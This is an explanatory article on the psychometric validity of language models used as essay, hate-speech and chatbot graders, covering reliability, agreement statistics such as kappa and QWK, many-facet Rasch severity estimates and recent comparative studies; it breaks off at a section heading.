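# Psychometric validity of language models used as graders and raters

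## What a grade from a language model is meant to measure

A model grader is a language model that assigns scores to texts under a fixed instruction and fixed settings. Much of the literature calls it an "LLM (large language model) judge". Model graders mark essays and exam answers, label social media posts and compare the output of other models. Psychologists and education researchers have studied human graders for more than a century. Their field, psychometrics, is about measuring qualities that nobody can observe directly. Its central problem, which applies equally to model graders, is that producing a score is much easier than showing that it measures what its users take it to measure.

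To mark an essay, a language model receives an instruction, the student's text and a rubric, which lists the criteria and describes what a text at each score level looks like, say from 1 to 6. The model returns text containing a score, such as 4, perhaps with sub-scores for organisation and grammar and a few sentences of reasons. A small program usually extracts the score.

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) gave nine models social media comments from a collection that 11,143 people had already labelled. Each model received a description of the task, the comment, and the same ten survey questions that the human annotators had answered, on matters such as insult, dehumanisation and calls for violence. Nine questions offered five possible answers, and the last, on whether the comment was hate speech overall, offered three. A statistical model combines the ten coded answers for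 each comment into a single hatefulness score.

In the third use, an AI developer wants to know which of two chatbots is better. The model grader receives a user's question and both chatbots' answers, and returns "A", "B" or "tie" rather than a score. The developer repeats this over many questions, counts the wins, and uses the totals to draw a conclusion about the chatbots rather than about any one pair of answers.

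### The trait and the rubric

The outputs in these three cases are meant to measure writing skill, hatefulness and helpfulness, qualities that psychometricians call traits or constructs. A useful definition of a construct describes what having more or less of it looks like. For instance, the hate speech scale that Sachdeva and Boudol used runs from supportive or neutral speech through disrespect, insult, humiliation and dehumanisation to incitement to violence and calls for genocide.

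A rubric is meant to measure the trait, and it can fail in two ways, both described in the field's main reference work, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (AERA, APA and NCME, 2014). Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test leaves out part of the trait, as an anxiety test does if it covers only bodily symptoms. Construct-irrelevant variance is differences in scores caused by something other than the trait, as when a mathematics test is so wordy that weak readers fail it. Graders can introduce this variance too. The *Standards* gives the example of handwriting, which has no bearing on the content of an essay but may sway the person marking it.

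Model graders mostly receive typed text, so handwriting rarely affects their grades, but tone, length and formatting still can. Whether any of these is irrelevant depends on how the trait being graded is defined. A confident tone may well be part of persuasive writing, but it is not part of a research paper's scientific merit. Anyone who says that a grader is biased by tone has therefore taken a position on what the grader should measure, and it helps to state that position before collecting scores.

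### Why a consistent score can still be wrong

Reliability is the extent to which scores would stay the same if somebody repeated the scoring under conditions regarded as equivalent. Validity is the extent to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the intended trait and using it as planned. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI systems, illustrates the difference with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings are consistent but wrong.

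If a language model's only error is to add the same amount to every grade, it still ranks texts correctly, and the error matters only when a grade is compared with a fixed cutoff. If the model instead gives higher grades to texts with a certain tone, and tone isn't part of what the grade is meant to measure, the ranking can be wrong too. Scoring the same texts again won't reveal this error, because their tone hasn't changed.

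APA and its partners conclude that systematic errors of this kind "reduce validity but not reliability/precision". Their example is a wrong answer key, which marks the same correct answers wrong for every candidate, every time. When a grader compares two chatbot answers, the equivalent error is position bias, a tendency to favour whichever answer comes first (or second). The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter lists position bias among the errors that reliability analysis misses.

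The hate speech ratings showed a similar problem. The nine models agreed well with one another on the question about violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). But Sachdeva and Boudol found that the question's five answer options did not fully work as an ascending scale, because reaching a higher option did not consistently take a more hateful comment than reaching the option below it.

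If a grader's scores for the same essay vary widely from one run to the next, they cannot track its quality closely, whatever the rubric. Validity therefore requires some reliability, though more reliability is not always better. APA and its partners point out that extended written answers usually yield less reliable scores than multiple-choice questions do, but can still be a more direct measure of what the tester cares about.

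### The parts of a score

Classical test theory, the oldest formal treatment, models an observed score as a true score plus error. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, write this in the standard form, X = T + E. Reliability is the variance of T divided by the variance of X, or the share of the variation in observed scores that reflects differences between true scores.

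"True" is a misleading word here. The true score is the average that a text would get over endless repetitions of the scoring procedure. If every repetition rewards a confident tone, the reward is part of the true score. For model graders it is more useful to split things further. Let the score of text *t* from grader *g* on run *r* be

$$X_{tgr} = Q_t + S_g + D_{tg} + I_t + E_{tgr}$$

*Q* is the quality of the text on the trait. *S* is the grader's severity, its tendency to score lower or higher than other graders given the same texts. It is negative for a strict grader and positive for a lenient one. *D* is grader-by-text disagreement, which is how much higher or lower this grader scores this text than its severity would suggest. *I* covers irrelevant influences that graders share; an irrelevant influence that affects only one grader is part of *D*. *E* is run-to-run noise, which arises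 because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

Here is one essay on a six-point scale. All the numbers are invented.

| Part | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the essay | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Severity of grader A | −0.4 | 2.8 |
| Grader A's disagreement over this essay | −0.2 | 2.6 |
| Confident, polished tone | +0.8 | 3.4 |
| Noise on this run | +0.3 | 3.7 |

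Grader A has to give a whole number, so it returns a 4. On a second run the noise might be −0.3, which brings the total to 3.1 and the mark to 3. Grader B is lenient, with a severity of +0.3, a disagreement of +0.1, the same 0.8 for tone and no noise. Its total is 4.4, so it also returns a 4. It agrees exactly with grader A's first run, but both marks are a point above the 3 that the essay's quality would earn. Averaging over many graders and runs would cancel out severity, disagreement and noise but not tone, so the average would settle at 4.0, which is still 0.8 too high.

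The same applies to a whole batch of essays. Suppose the scores have a variance of 1.0, of which 0.5 comes from quality, 0.2 from irrelevant influences that graders share, 0.2 from disagreement between graders and 0.1 from noise (these figures are also invented, and the parts are assumed to be unrelated). If one grader scores the essays twice, the two sets of scores correlate at 0.9, because everything except the noise repeats. If two different graders score them, the correlation is 0.7, because only quality and the shared influences repeat. Both correlations are legitimate reliabilities, but they use different definitions of repeating the procedure, which is why the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing calls on testers to state their definition. Most users have in mind a third figure, the 0.5 that comes from quality.

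*Q* and *I* are both properties of the text, so they do not change with the grader or the run. Scores alone cannot separate them, however many there are. Doing so requires additional information, such as a second version of the essay with the same content and a plainer tone, or trusted scores from people whom the tone did not affect.

The sum is also a simplification. Scores are whole numbers capped at 6, so a lenient grader cannot raise an essay that already has a 6. The many-facet Rasch model, a statistical model that places texts, rubric items and graders on one scale, deals with this by adding the parts in log-odds instead of marks. A rubric with several criteria also needs more terms. When texts, criteria and graders all vary, the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter counts seven sources of variance: one for each of the three, one for each pair, and one for all three together.

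### What researchers knew about human raters

Most of these parts had names long before language models existed. Severity and its opposite, leniency, are the simplest of the classical rater effects. Halo occurs when a rater's overall impression influences sub-scores that should be judged separately. The psychologist Edward Thorndike wrote about it in 1920. Central tendency is the habit of rating everybody as about average. It does not fit neatly into the sum above, because it lowers high scores and raises low ones rather than shifting them all in one direction. Drift is a change in a rater's severity over time, and Peh and colleagues note that it calls for continued monitoring. With a model grader, the obvious worry is that the provider changes the version behind the same name.

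Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the ratings*, reviewed the literature on these effects and found that researchers disagreed about how to define several of them, and disagreed even more about which statistics should measure them. Two studies could use "halo" for different things. Balzer and Sulsky (1992), in *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research*, still found no agreed definition of halo. Part of the difficulty is that some halo is real. A student who organises an essay well often writes good sentences too, so sub-scores should correlate to some degree. Texas Wesleyan University's *Performance Appraisal Part 2*, a textbook chapter, therefore separates "true halo" from halo error. A high correlation between sub-scores does not show which of the two produced it.

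According to Dartmouth's *Common Rater Errors*, a guide to staff appraisal, human raters are usually unaware of making these errors. If that is right, asking raters whether they were fair is a poor way to check. The reasons a model grader gives for its score may be no better a check.

### From a score to a use

According to APA and its partners, validity belongs to a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use, and it is incorrect to speak of "the validity of the test" without specifying both. They would object to asking whether a language model is "a valid grader" for the same reason. The same essay scores might be good enough for choosing which drafts a teacher reads first but not nearly good enough for deciding who gets into university. Decisions that are hard to reverse also need more precise scores.

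To validate a use, on this view, is to build an argument for it and then look for the weak places. Peh and colleagues summarise the version that the measurement theorist Michael Kane set out in 2013, a chain of four inferences. For the essay it would go roughly like this:

1. *Scoring.* The 4 reflects the rubric, properly applied to this essay.
2. *Generalisation.* The student would get about the same score on similar tasks, with other topics and other qualified graders.
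3. *Extrapolation.* Students who score well on such tasks also write well where it matters, in coursework or at a job.
4. *Decision.* Given all that, it is reasonable to place students who score 4 or above in the advanced class.

Good evidence for one step does not support the others. Much of the discussion of model graders concerns the first step and part of the second, but the rest can fail even with a perfect grader. Peh and colleagues say the most important finding on performance tests is that people's results depend heavily on which tasks they happen to get, so a dependable score needs many tasks. A single essay therefore can't provide one, even if it is marked flawlessly. For the chatbots, the weak step may be extrapolation, because the answers that win comparisons aren't necessarily the ones that leave users better off.

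APA and its partners divide responsibility for validity evidence between a test's developer and its user, and the user must supply the evidence for any use the developer has not supported. A school that uses a general-purpose model to grade essays will usually have to supply that evidence itself. This includes checking how the model arrives at its scores, since the associations ask for evidence that judges apply the intended criteria and are not swayed by irrelevant ones.

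Some theorists object that this definition of validity combines a question of fact, whether a score measures writing skill, with a question of policy, whether a school should act on the score given the consequences. The objection has some force, because a grader could measure writing skill very well and the placement rule could still be a bad one. In practice, researchers can keep the two questions separate by stating which inference they are testing, as the chain of inferences already requires.

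The 2014 edition of the *Standards* predates today's language-model graders and is being revised. The three associations announced a revision committee in AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024). In a survey of NCME members reported by Zahner, respondents asked for the new edition to address AI, machine learning and automation. In 2026 AERA and NCME held a joint session on the chapters that cover scoring and other topics. According to NCME's June *President's Message* (2026), the revision was on track for public comment in early fall. As of August, the new edition had not come out, and NCME was planning a webinar on the revised text.

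## What agreement with human graders shows and what it hides

The usual evidence that a model grader works is that its scores agree with human scores. This evidence is easy to get because many collections of texts have already been scored by people. Its strength depends on the statistic used to measure agreement and on the quality of the human scores.

### Agreement by chance

Percent agreement is the share of texts that two graders give the same score. Suppose a teacher and a model grade the same 200 essays, each passes 90% of the essays, and they agree on 85% of the 200.

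| | Model passes | Model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher passes | 165 | 15 | 180 |
| Teacher fails | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

Two graders who each passed 90% of the essays at random, without reading any, would both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. They would therefore agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible:

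$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.17$$

In this formula, $p_o$ stands for how often the two graders actually agreed (85%), and $p_e$ for how often they would have agreed by chance (82%). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. Kappa is so low here because the model failed only five of the 20 essays that the teacher failed, as the table shows. A school using the model to find struggling writers would miss most of them.

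Kappa also depends on how common each score is. If both graders passed half of the essays and still agreed on 85%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.70. A low kappa can therefore mean the grader is poor, or that nearly all the texts deserve the same score. The full table of both graders' scores is more informative than kappa or percent agreement.

### Offsets and large disagreements

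On a six-point scale, a 4 against a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5, but plain kappa treats them alike. Quadratically weighted kappa (QWK) squares the size of each disagreement, so a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one:

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared difference between the two scores}}{\text{average squared difference if the scores were paired at random}}$$

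The Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Suppose the teacher gives four essays a 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the model gives them a 1, 2, 3 and 4. The correlation is 1 even though the two never agree exactly, because it uses only each score's distance from that grader's own average, and subtracting a point from every score leaves those distances unchanged. QWK is lower because it compares the average squared difference between the paired scores, which is 1, with the 3.5 expected from random pairing. That gives 1 − 1/3.5, or about 0.71.

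Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) combines a model's average offset from human scores with other kinds of disagreement, so it can hide the offset. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026), several models scored 24,728 school essays from 1 to 6. With the full rubric in the instruction, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 reached almost the same QWK against the human scores, 0.60 and 0.59. But the first averaged 0.05 points below the human scores and the second 0.34 points below, which could matter a good deal to students near a cutoff.

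### A comparison of 21 model graders

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models, the newest released in March 2026. The models mostly compared pairs of chatbot answers, from three collections. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons with experts' preferences, JudgeBench has 350 items labeled for objective correctness, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer.

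On MT-Bench, the models agreed with the human verdict 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were 0.38 to 0.51. The gap between the two figures ranged from 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points across models. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

Chance agreement, to which Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between percent agreement and kappa, can explain only part of it. If the three possible verdicts on MT-Bench (A, B and tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be about a third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. They report about 0.48. The likely reason is that their percent agreement leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while their kappa seems to include them. Much of the gap would then come from models choosing a winner where people saw none. The numbers fit much better on RewardBench, which has no ties. Claude Opus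 4.6 agreed on 94.3% of pairs there, which should give a kappa of about 0.89, and the reported value is 0.88. So 85% does overstate how well these models match people on MT-Bench, but partly because it omits comparisons that are hard for the models.

The models also ranked differently on different collections. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench and the second-lowest on JudgeBench. The answer people prefer may not be the correct one, so the two collections measure different traits, and good agreement on one is only weak evidence of good agreement on the other.

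The study also measured position bias by showing each model every pair of answers in both orders. A grader that judges only content and calls no ties should then choose the answer shown first half of the time. Position bias is the distance between a model's actual share and one half. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Frequent ties could also change this number, so the flip rate, the share of pairs for which swapping the answers changes the verdict, is easier to interpret.

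Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent when it judged the same MT-Bench material several times, with a retest reliability of 0.992, the highest in the study. Yet swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs and 37% of JudgeBench pairs. Random variation can explain very few of those changes in a model this stable. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a retest reliability of 0.988, changed its verdict on 12% and 22% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.6 on 4% and 2%, so the problem is much smaller in some models. Users can run both orders and accept only the verdicts that are the same in both.

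These results are limited because the experimenters gave all the models a single comparison instruction and switched off or restricted step-by-step reasoning where they could. Models that reason before they answer may behave differently. The same limits apply to the more reassuring finding that the difference in length between two answers had almost no correlation with the verdict (below 0.011 for every model).

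### The customary thresholds

Well before today's language models, testing companies had to decide how much agreement with human graders was enough. Their most common rules come from *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012), which covers high-stakes tests in which software supplements human scoring.

| Statistic | Threshold | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
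| QWK or correlation between machine and human scores | At least 0.70 | Whether the machine's scores track human scores at all closely |
| Drop from human–human to human–machine agreement | At most 0.10 | Whether the machine is a much worse match for a human grader than a second human would be |
| Difference between average machine and human scores, in standard deviations | At most 0.15 | Whether the machine is too strict or too lenient overall |

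Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, explain the 0.70 threshold by noting that its square is about 0.5, so the machine accounts for roughly half of the variance in scores. But there is no particular reason to set the cutoff at one half. Liu, Brew and colleagues (2014), in *Automated Scoring of Constructed-Response Science Items*, call the choice of kappa thresholds "rather arbitrary". For their own low-stakes items, they used a graded scale on which 0.41 to 0.60 counts as moderate.

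The three rules work better together. The model that scored every essay one point too low passes the first with a QWK of 0.71, but it clearly fails the third because its average is about 0.9 standard deviations too low. The second rule depends on how well the human graders agree with each other. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two people reach a kappa of 0.80 with each other and the machine reaches 0.60 with a person, so the drop is 0.20 and the machine fails. But if two people reach only 0.35, a machine at 0.30 would pass, which may only mean that neither the people nor the machine are scoring the texts well.

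### When the human scores are wrong

Every statistic so far treats the human score as the standard, although human scores contain severity, disagreement and noise as well. Random error in the human scores makes a model grader look worse than it is. If two independent human ratings of each text are available, there is a standard correction:

$$r_{MT} = \frac{r_{MH}}{\sqrt{r_{HH}}}$$

Here $r_{MH}$ is the correlation between the model and one human rating, $r_{HH}$ the correlation between two human ratings, and $r_{MT}$ the estimated correlation between the model and the human true score. Casabianca and colleagues report results for an English test item that asked pupils to describe a picture. Two human ratings correlated at 0.82 ($r_{HH}$), and the scoring software's corrected correlation ($r_{MT}$) was 0.99. Its uncorrected correlation ($r_{MH}$) must therefore have been about 0.90, so the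 software agreed with a human rater more closely than a second human did.

The correction assumes that human errors are random and unrelated to the machine's errors. The human "true" score also includes any irrelevant preferences that the raters share. If people and the model both reward a confident tone, the corrected correlation rises without any improvement in the measurement.

Differences in rater severity do not average out when each rater sees a different mix of texts. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) reanalysed ratings that OpenAI had collected to compare ways of producing news summaries. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries from 1 to 7 for coherence, factual accuracy, coverage and overall quality. Where two people rated the same summary, QWK ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. These values are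 low partly because most raters gave many 7s, which lowers kappa in the same way as the 90% pass rate did. On accuracy, two raters gave the same score 68.5% of the time.

They then used a many-facet Rasch model to separate the quality of the summaries from the raters' severity and their habit of using only the middle of the scale. By raw averages, the best system was T5, which scored between the human-written summaries and a simple baseline, the first three sentences of each article. After the adjustment, two systems trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. One of the two had received many of its scores from an unusually severe rater who also favoured the middle of the scale.

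Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call this a proof of concept, and the new ranking is tentative. Many summaries had only one rater. The researchers could not estimate a joint model of all the systems, so they fitted a separate one for each, which makes comparisons between systems less certain. Even so, if the reference scores used to validate a model grader depend on which rater happened to get which text, a grader that judged every summary correctly would seem to make mistakes.

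### Texts with more than one defensible score

A model can disagree with a human rater without making an error. Suppose a rater must say whether a comment is toxic, yes or no, and picks "no" but thinks either answer is reasonable because it depends on the context. If a model also rates both answers as reasonable but outputs "yes", the two count as disagreeing, even though their judgments of the comment are the same. A second model that rates only "no" as reasonable counts as agreeing with the rater.

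Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, compared forcing raters to choose one answer with letting them mark every answer they consider reasonable. They tested nine commercial models as graders on 11 rating tasks. In the worst case, the grader chosen by its forced-choice agreement performed 31% worse than the grader chosen with the fuller ratings.

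An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), separates three reasons why human ratings of one text vary. People interpret the task differently, their attention lapses, or they have to pick one of several answers they find reasonable. A majority vote corrects fairly well for lapses of attention, but not for a shared habit of answering "no" when in doubt. A model that answers "yes" when in doubt will then look inaccurate however many people vote. The remedy is to let raters mark several answers or to add a "maybe" option with a clear rule for when to use it.

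### Whether a model can replace a human grader

If people disagree with one another, no one person will match the majority score every time either. The best achievable agreement therefore varies by task, and we need to know it to judge whether a model's agreement of 0.6 is good. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that avoids this problem by comparing the model with individual people. The test needs at least three human raters and between 50 and 100 texts.

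1. Set one person's scores aside.
2. For each text, see whether the model or that person comes closer to the scores of the remaining people. A tie counts for both.
3. Test whether the model does at least about as well as the person over all the texts. The test includes a small allowance in the model's favour, because human ratings cost more.
4. Repeat this for every person, with a statistical correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

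Calderon and colleagues tested six models with four types of prompt on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one combination of model and prompt passed.

Their test requires the same people to rate all the texts, which seldom happens in large projects. A successor, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), removes this requirement. It draws a few human ratings for each text, replaces one of them at random with the model's, and measures how much disagreement within the group rises. By default, the model passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10%. With one standard instruction, 71 of 201 combinations of model and collection passed (35%). When each model used whichever of five instructions suited it best, 95 passed (47%). These rates count each model separately, so they can't be compared directly with the earlier figure of nine out of ten, which counts collections on which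 at least one model passed. In both studies success depended on the task, so a pass on one kind of text doesn't justify using the model on another.

Both tests check whether a model can stand in for a typical member of a particular group of raters, which is often what matters in practice. But they still measure agreement, so a model can pass by sharing the group's mistakes. Omar and colleagues advise against using their test when the human raters barely agree among themselves, because there is then too little common judgment to preserve.

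### Evidence from outcomes

Agreement was one of five kinds of evidence that Williamson and colleagues asked for. The others were a good fit between the scoring method and the purpose of the test, associations with independent measures, scores that stay consistent across tasks and test forms, and acceptable consequences for the people tested, including subgroups. For essays, an independent measure might be the same students' marks in later coursework. If the model's scores predict those marks as well as human scores do, that supports the extrapolation step in Kane's chain, which agreement on the essays alone cannot support.

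Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, ran a rare test of this kind. They had 16 models rate seven aspects of teaching from transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons in four American school districts. Trained experts had already rated the same lessons from video. The data also included value-added measures, which estimate how much more a teacher's pupils learned in a year than their earlier results and circumstances would predict. For every pair of lessons, the researchers checked whether the model ranked them in the same order as the experts did, and in the same order as the learning gains.

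The models' ratings were more closely related to one another than to the experts' ratings. Models that agreed more with the experts were no better at identifying the classes that learned more, and many models' ratings were negatively related to learning. Combining models did not help. Hardy and Kim tried giving more weight to models that knew more about teaching and, separately, counting only the cases on which three models agreed. Both methods often made the ratings match learning less closely, as one would expect if the models share an irrelevant influence that averaging cannot remove.

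They estimate that the choice of model and instruction reliably accounts for only 15% of the variation in the size of the errors, and conclude that trying other models or instructions is unlikely to fix the problem. But the 95% interval for the instruction's share alone runs from almost zero to 58%, so the data are less decisive than that conclusion suggests.

Learning gains are also a noisy standard for judging ratings of a single lesson, because a value-added measure covers a teacher's whole year. Even an accurate rating of one lesson would predict a year's learning only loosely, and the models read only part of a transcript while the experts watched the video. A weak correlation would therefore not by itself show that the models are poor raters. The negative correlations are more worrying, because a school that used such ratings to identify its best teachers could end up favouring those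 whose pupils learned less.

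## How strict model graders are and how their scores are calibrated

A school that passes everyone above a fixed mark needs to know how strict its grader is. Psychometricians call this severity and often measure it with the many-facet Rasch model, which J. M. Linacre set out in 1989 for panels of human raters.

### The many-facet Rasch model

The Rasch model describes how likely a grader is to give a certain score rather than the score just below it. In slightly simpler notation than Peh and colleagues use, it is

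$$\ln \frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_t - \delta_i - \lambda_g - \tau_k$$

Here $P_k$ is the probability that grader *g* gives text *t* the score *k* on item *i*, where an item can be an essay question or one criterion in a rubric. Dividing it by the probability of the next lower score gives the odds of the higher one. The logarithm of these odds has a unit, the logit. On the right-hand side:

- $\theta_t$ is the quality of the text.
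- $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of the item. It is high for a criterion on which few texts do well.
- $\lambda_g$ is the grader's severity. The model subtracts it, so a strict grader has a positive value here, the reverse of the sign in the simple sum of score parts given earlier.
- $\tau_k$ is the threshold for score *k*, or how hard it is to get from the score below to this one.

Suppose grader A is equally likely to give an essay a 3 or a 4, so the odds of a 4 rather than a 3 are 1. Grader B is one logit stricter, which divides those odds by *e*, about 2.72. Grader B's odds are therefore 0.37, and its probability of giving a 4 rather than a 3 is 27% instead of 50%. If grader A would choose the 4 nine times out of ten, grader B's odds would be 3.3 instead of 9, and its probability 77% instead of 90%.

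A logit is worth a different number of points in different parts of the scale. On a six-point scale with thresholds one logit apart, a grader who is one logit stricter gives a middling essay about 0.95 points less on average (2.5 instead of 3.5). An excellent essay loses only about 0.45 points (5.2 instead of 5.7), because its scores are already near the maximum.

The equation fixes only the differences in severity between graders, so someone has to choose the zero point. The usual convention is to set the average grader to zero, according to Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* and the other documentation for its Facets program. Removing one very strict grader from a panel then makes all the others look stricter. The alternative is to set the human raters to zero, or to build the scale from human ratings and then place the models on it.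 Sachdeva and Boudol did the latter for hate speech and found every model less severe than the median human rater.

After fitting the model, analysts check how well it predicts each grader's scores. For every score, they square the difference between the actual and predicted values and divide the result by the predicted variance. The average of these ratios is the outfit mean square, which a few scores far from their predicted values can raise sharply. The infit mean square is the sum of the squared differences divided by the sum of the predicted variances, so outliers count for less. Both should be close to 1. A grader's scores are more erratic than predicted if the values are well above 1, and more regular than predicted if they are well below it. Scores are too regular when a grader gives nearly everything a middling score, but also when a grader separates good texts from bad ones more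 sharply than the rest of the panel.

The standard model assumes that all graders are equally consistent and that each grader is equally strict with every text, whatever text came before it. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, point out that real raters may violate all of these assumptions. Their extended model gives each grader its own consistency and its own bias towards each text, and allows for an effect of the preceding text. Order should matter less for a language model that receives every essay in a new conversation, though it could matter if a teacher pastes a whole class's work into a single conversation. In both models, $\theta$ includes any irrelevant influence that all the graders share.

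### Twelve graders on the same essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) is probably the largest test so far of how severely models grade essays. Twelve models from four providers scored 977 Portuguese and 1,400 English student essays, three times each. The Portuguese texts were practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which awards up to 200 points on each of five criteria, in steps of 40. The English essays came from four tasks in ASAP, a public collection from a 2012 scoring competition. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and the analysis plan before collecting the data. One model, Claude Sonnet 4, has no English results because its provider cut off access partway through.

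On the Portuguese essays, the models' average marks ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 points below it. The table shows half of the models, including those at both extremes. The typical error is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared difference from the human mark.

| Grader | Average difference from human marks (of 1,000) | Correlation with human marks | Typical error |
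|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 183 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 165 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 170 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 216 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 216 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 243 |

The spread of 219 points averages 44 points on each of the five criteria, which is more than a full step. Yet all 12 correlations with the human marks lie between 0.47 and 0.56. Someone choosing a grader by correlation would have picked Opus 4.6, which had the highest, even though its marks were much further from the human marks than Nova 2 Lite's.

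The spread in strictness is 2.7 logits on the Rasch scale, but the infit values ran from 0.11 to 0.78, so the data fit the Rasch model badly. This is probably because each grader's sub-scores for an essay moved together more than the model allows. Sunkavalli therefore relies mainly on raw points, which are safe to use here because every grader scored every essay and the simple averages put the graders in the same order as the Rasch model.

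The order also held up fairly well when Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese rubric, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89 between the two orders (1 means an identical order). When the English rubric was reworded, tau was only 0.56, so a statement such as "Haiku is the strictest grader of English essays" may hold for only one wording of the rubric.

The human marks for the Portuguese essays are a weak standard. They come from websites where students submit practice essays for correction. The collection gives one set of marks per essay and doesn't record who gave them or how many people marked each essay. If the marking there is generous, perhaps to encourage users, then some of Sonnet 4.6's 189-point gap from the human marks reflects that leniency rather than the model's severity. The 219-point spread between the models doesn't depend on the human marks, but noise in those marks lowers the models' correlations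 with them. On the English essays, the best models' correlations with one trained rater were 0.51 to 0.69, compared with 0.62 to 0.77 for a second trained rater.

Those English essays allow a better comparison with people, because two trained raters marked each one. The two raters' averages differed by 0.7% to 1.0% of the scale, depending on the task, while the strictest and most lenient models differed by 15% to 33%. Eleven graders will naturally have a wider range than two, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The models' severities still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human pair's. Every model was stricter than the human average on all four tasks.

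Human raters are not always that close. Eckes found in *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments* that the raters of a German language exam differed strongly in severity. The ASAP comparison may also make human raters look more alike in severity than they are. If several raters produced each of the two sets of marks, their individual severities would partly cancel out in the averages.

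Sunkavalli also tested whether severity distorts the choice of grader. Subtracting each model's offset changed the models' ranking on quadratically weighted kappa (QWK) no more than chance would. The test could have detected only reversals larger than about 0.11 in QWK, so smaller ones remain possible.

### A smaller study with milder results

Jiao, Song and Lee (2025) found more reassuring results in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*. Thirty American college students of Chinese each wrote two stories and two emails, using tasks from past AP Chinese exams. Two certified human raters and ten models then scored the 120 texts from 0 to 6. On the overall scores, seven of the models were within 0.3 logits of the panel's average, which the study treats as negligible. Of the other three, ChatGPT 3.5 was slightly lenient (−0.37), OpenAI o1 was strict (0.50) and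 Gemini 2.0 was very strict (1.25). One of the human raters (−0.81) was further from the average than every model except Gemini 2.0.

The two studies are closer in raw marks than they first appear. Averaged over the four tasks, the overall marks from Jiao and colleagues' ten models ran from 2.5 to 3.6, a spread of 18% of the scale, which is within Sunkavalli's range for English essays. The studies differ more clearly in how far the models marked below the human raters, which averaged about 7% of the scale for Jiao and colleagues' models and about 19% for Sunkavalli's 11 models on the English essays. The two human raters in the Chinese study also differed from each other by 7% of the scale, so their marks were a less exacting standard for the models to meet.

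The instructions may explain part of this. In one study, a human rater gave each model scored examples and advice on applying the rubric before scoring. Sunkavalli's models received only a rubric and a request for scores without any reasoning first. Scored examples could well bring a model's severity closer to that of humans, as they do when human raters are trained. But the rater who gave the models this guidance also supplied half of the human marks they were compared against, so that study partly measures how well a model can pick up one rater's habits. The two studies also used different languages, kinds of writing and models, and neither varied these one at a time.

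The fit statistics are less reassuring than the severities. Three models had infit and outfit values above the study's limit of 1.3 on the overall scores, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the three models that Jiao and colleagues favour. The two human raters had the lowest values, about 0.6. The researchers suggest that these raters may have tended to stay in the middle of the scale, but the low values could equally mean that they tracked the quality of the texts more closely than the models did. Thirty students are too few to settle such questions. The journal version, *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring* (2026), adds that the sample is too small for ranking models.

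A model's overall severity can be close to a human grader's because its errors cancel out. *Judging the Judges*, a conference paper on an English language arts assessment, reports a model that matched a human expert's severity overall but was more lenient on the development of ideas and stricter on language conventions.

### Strictness that changes with quality

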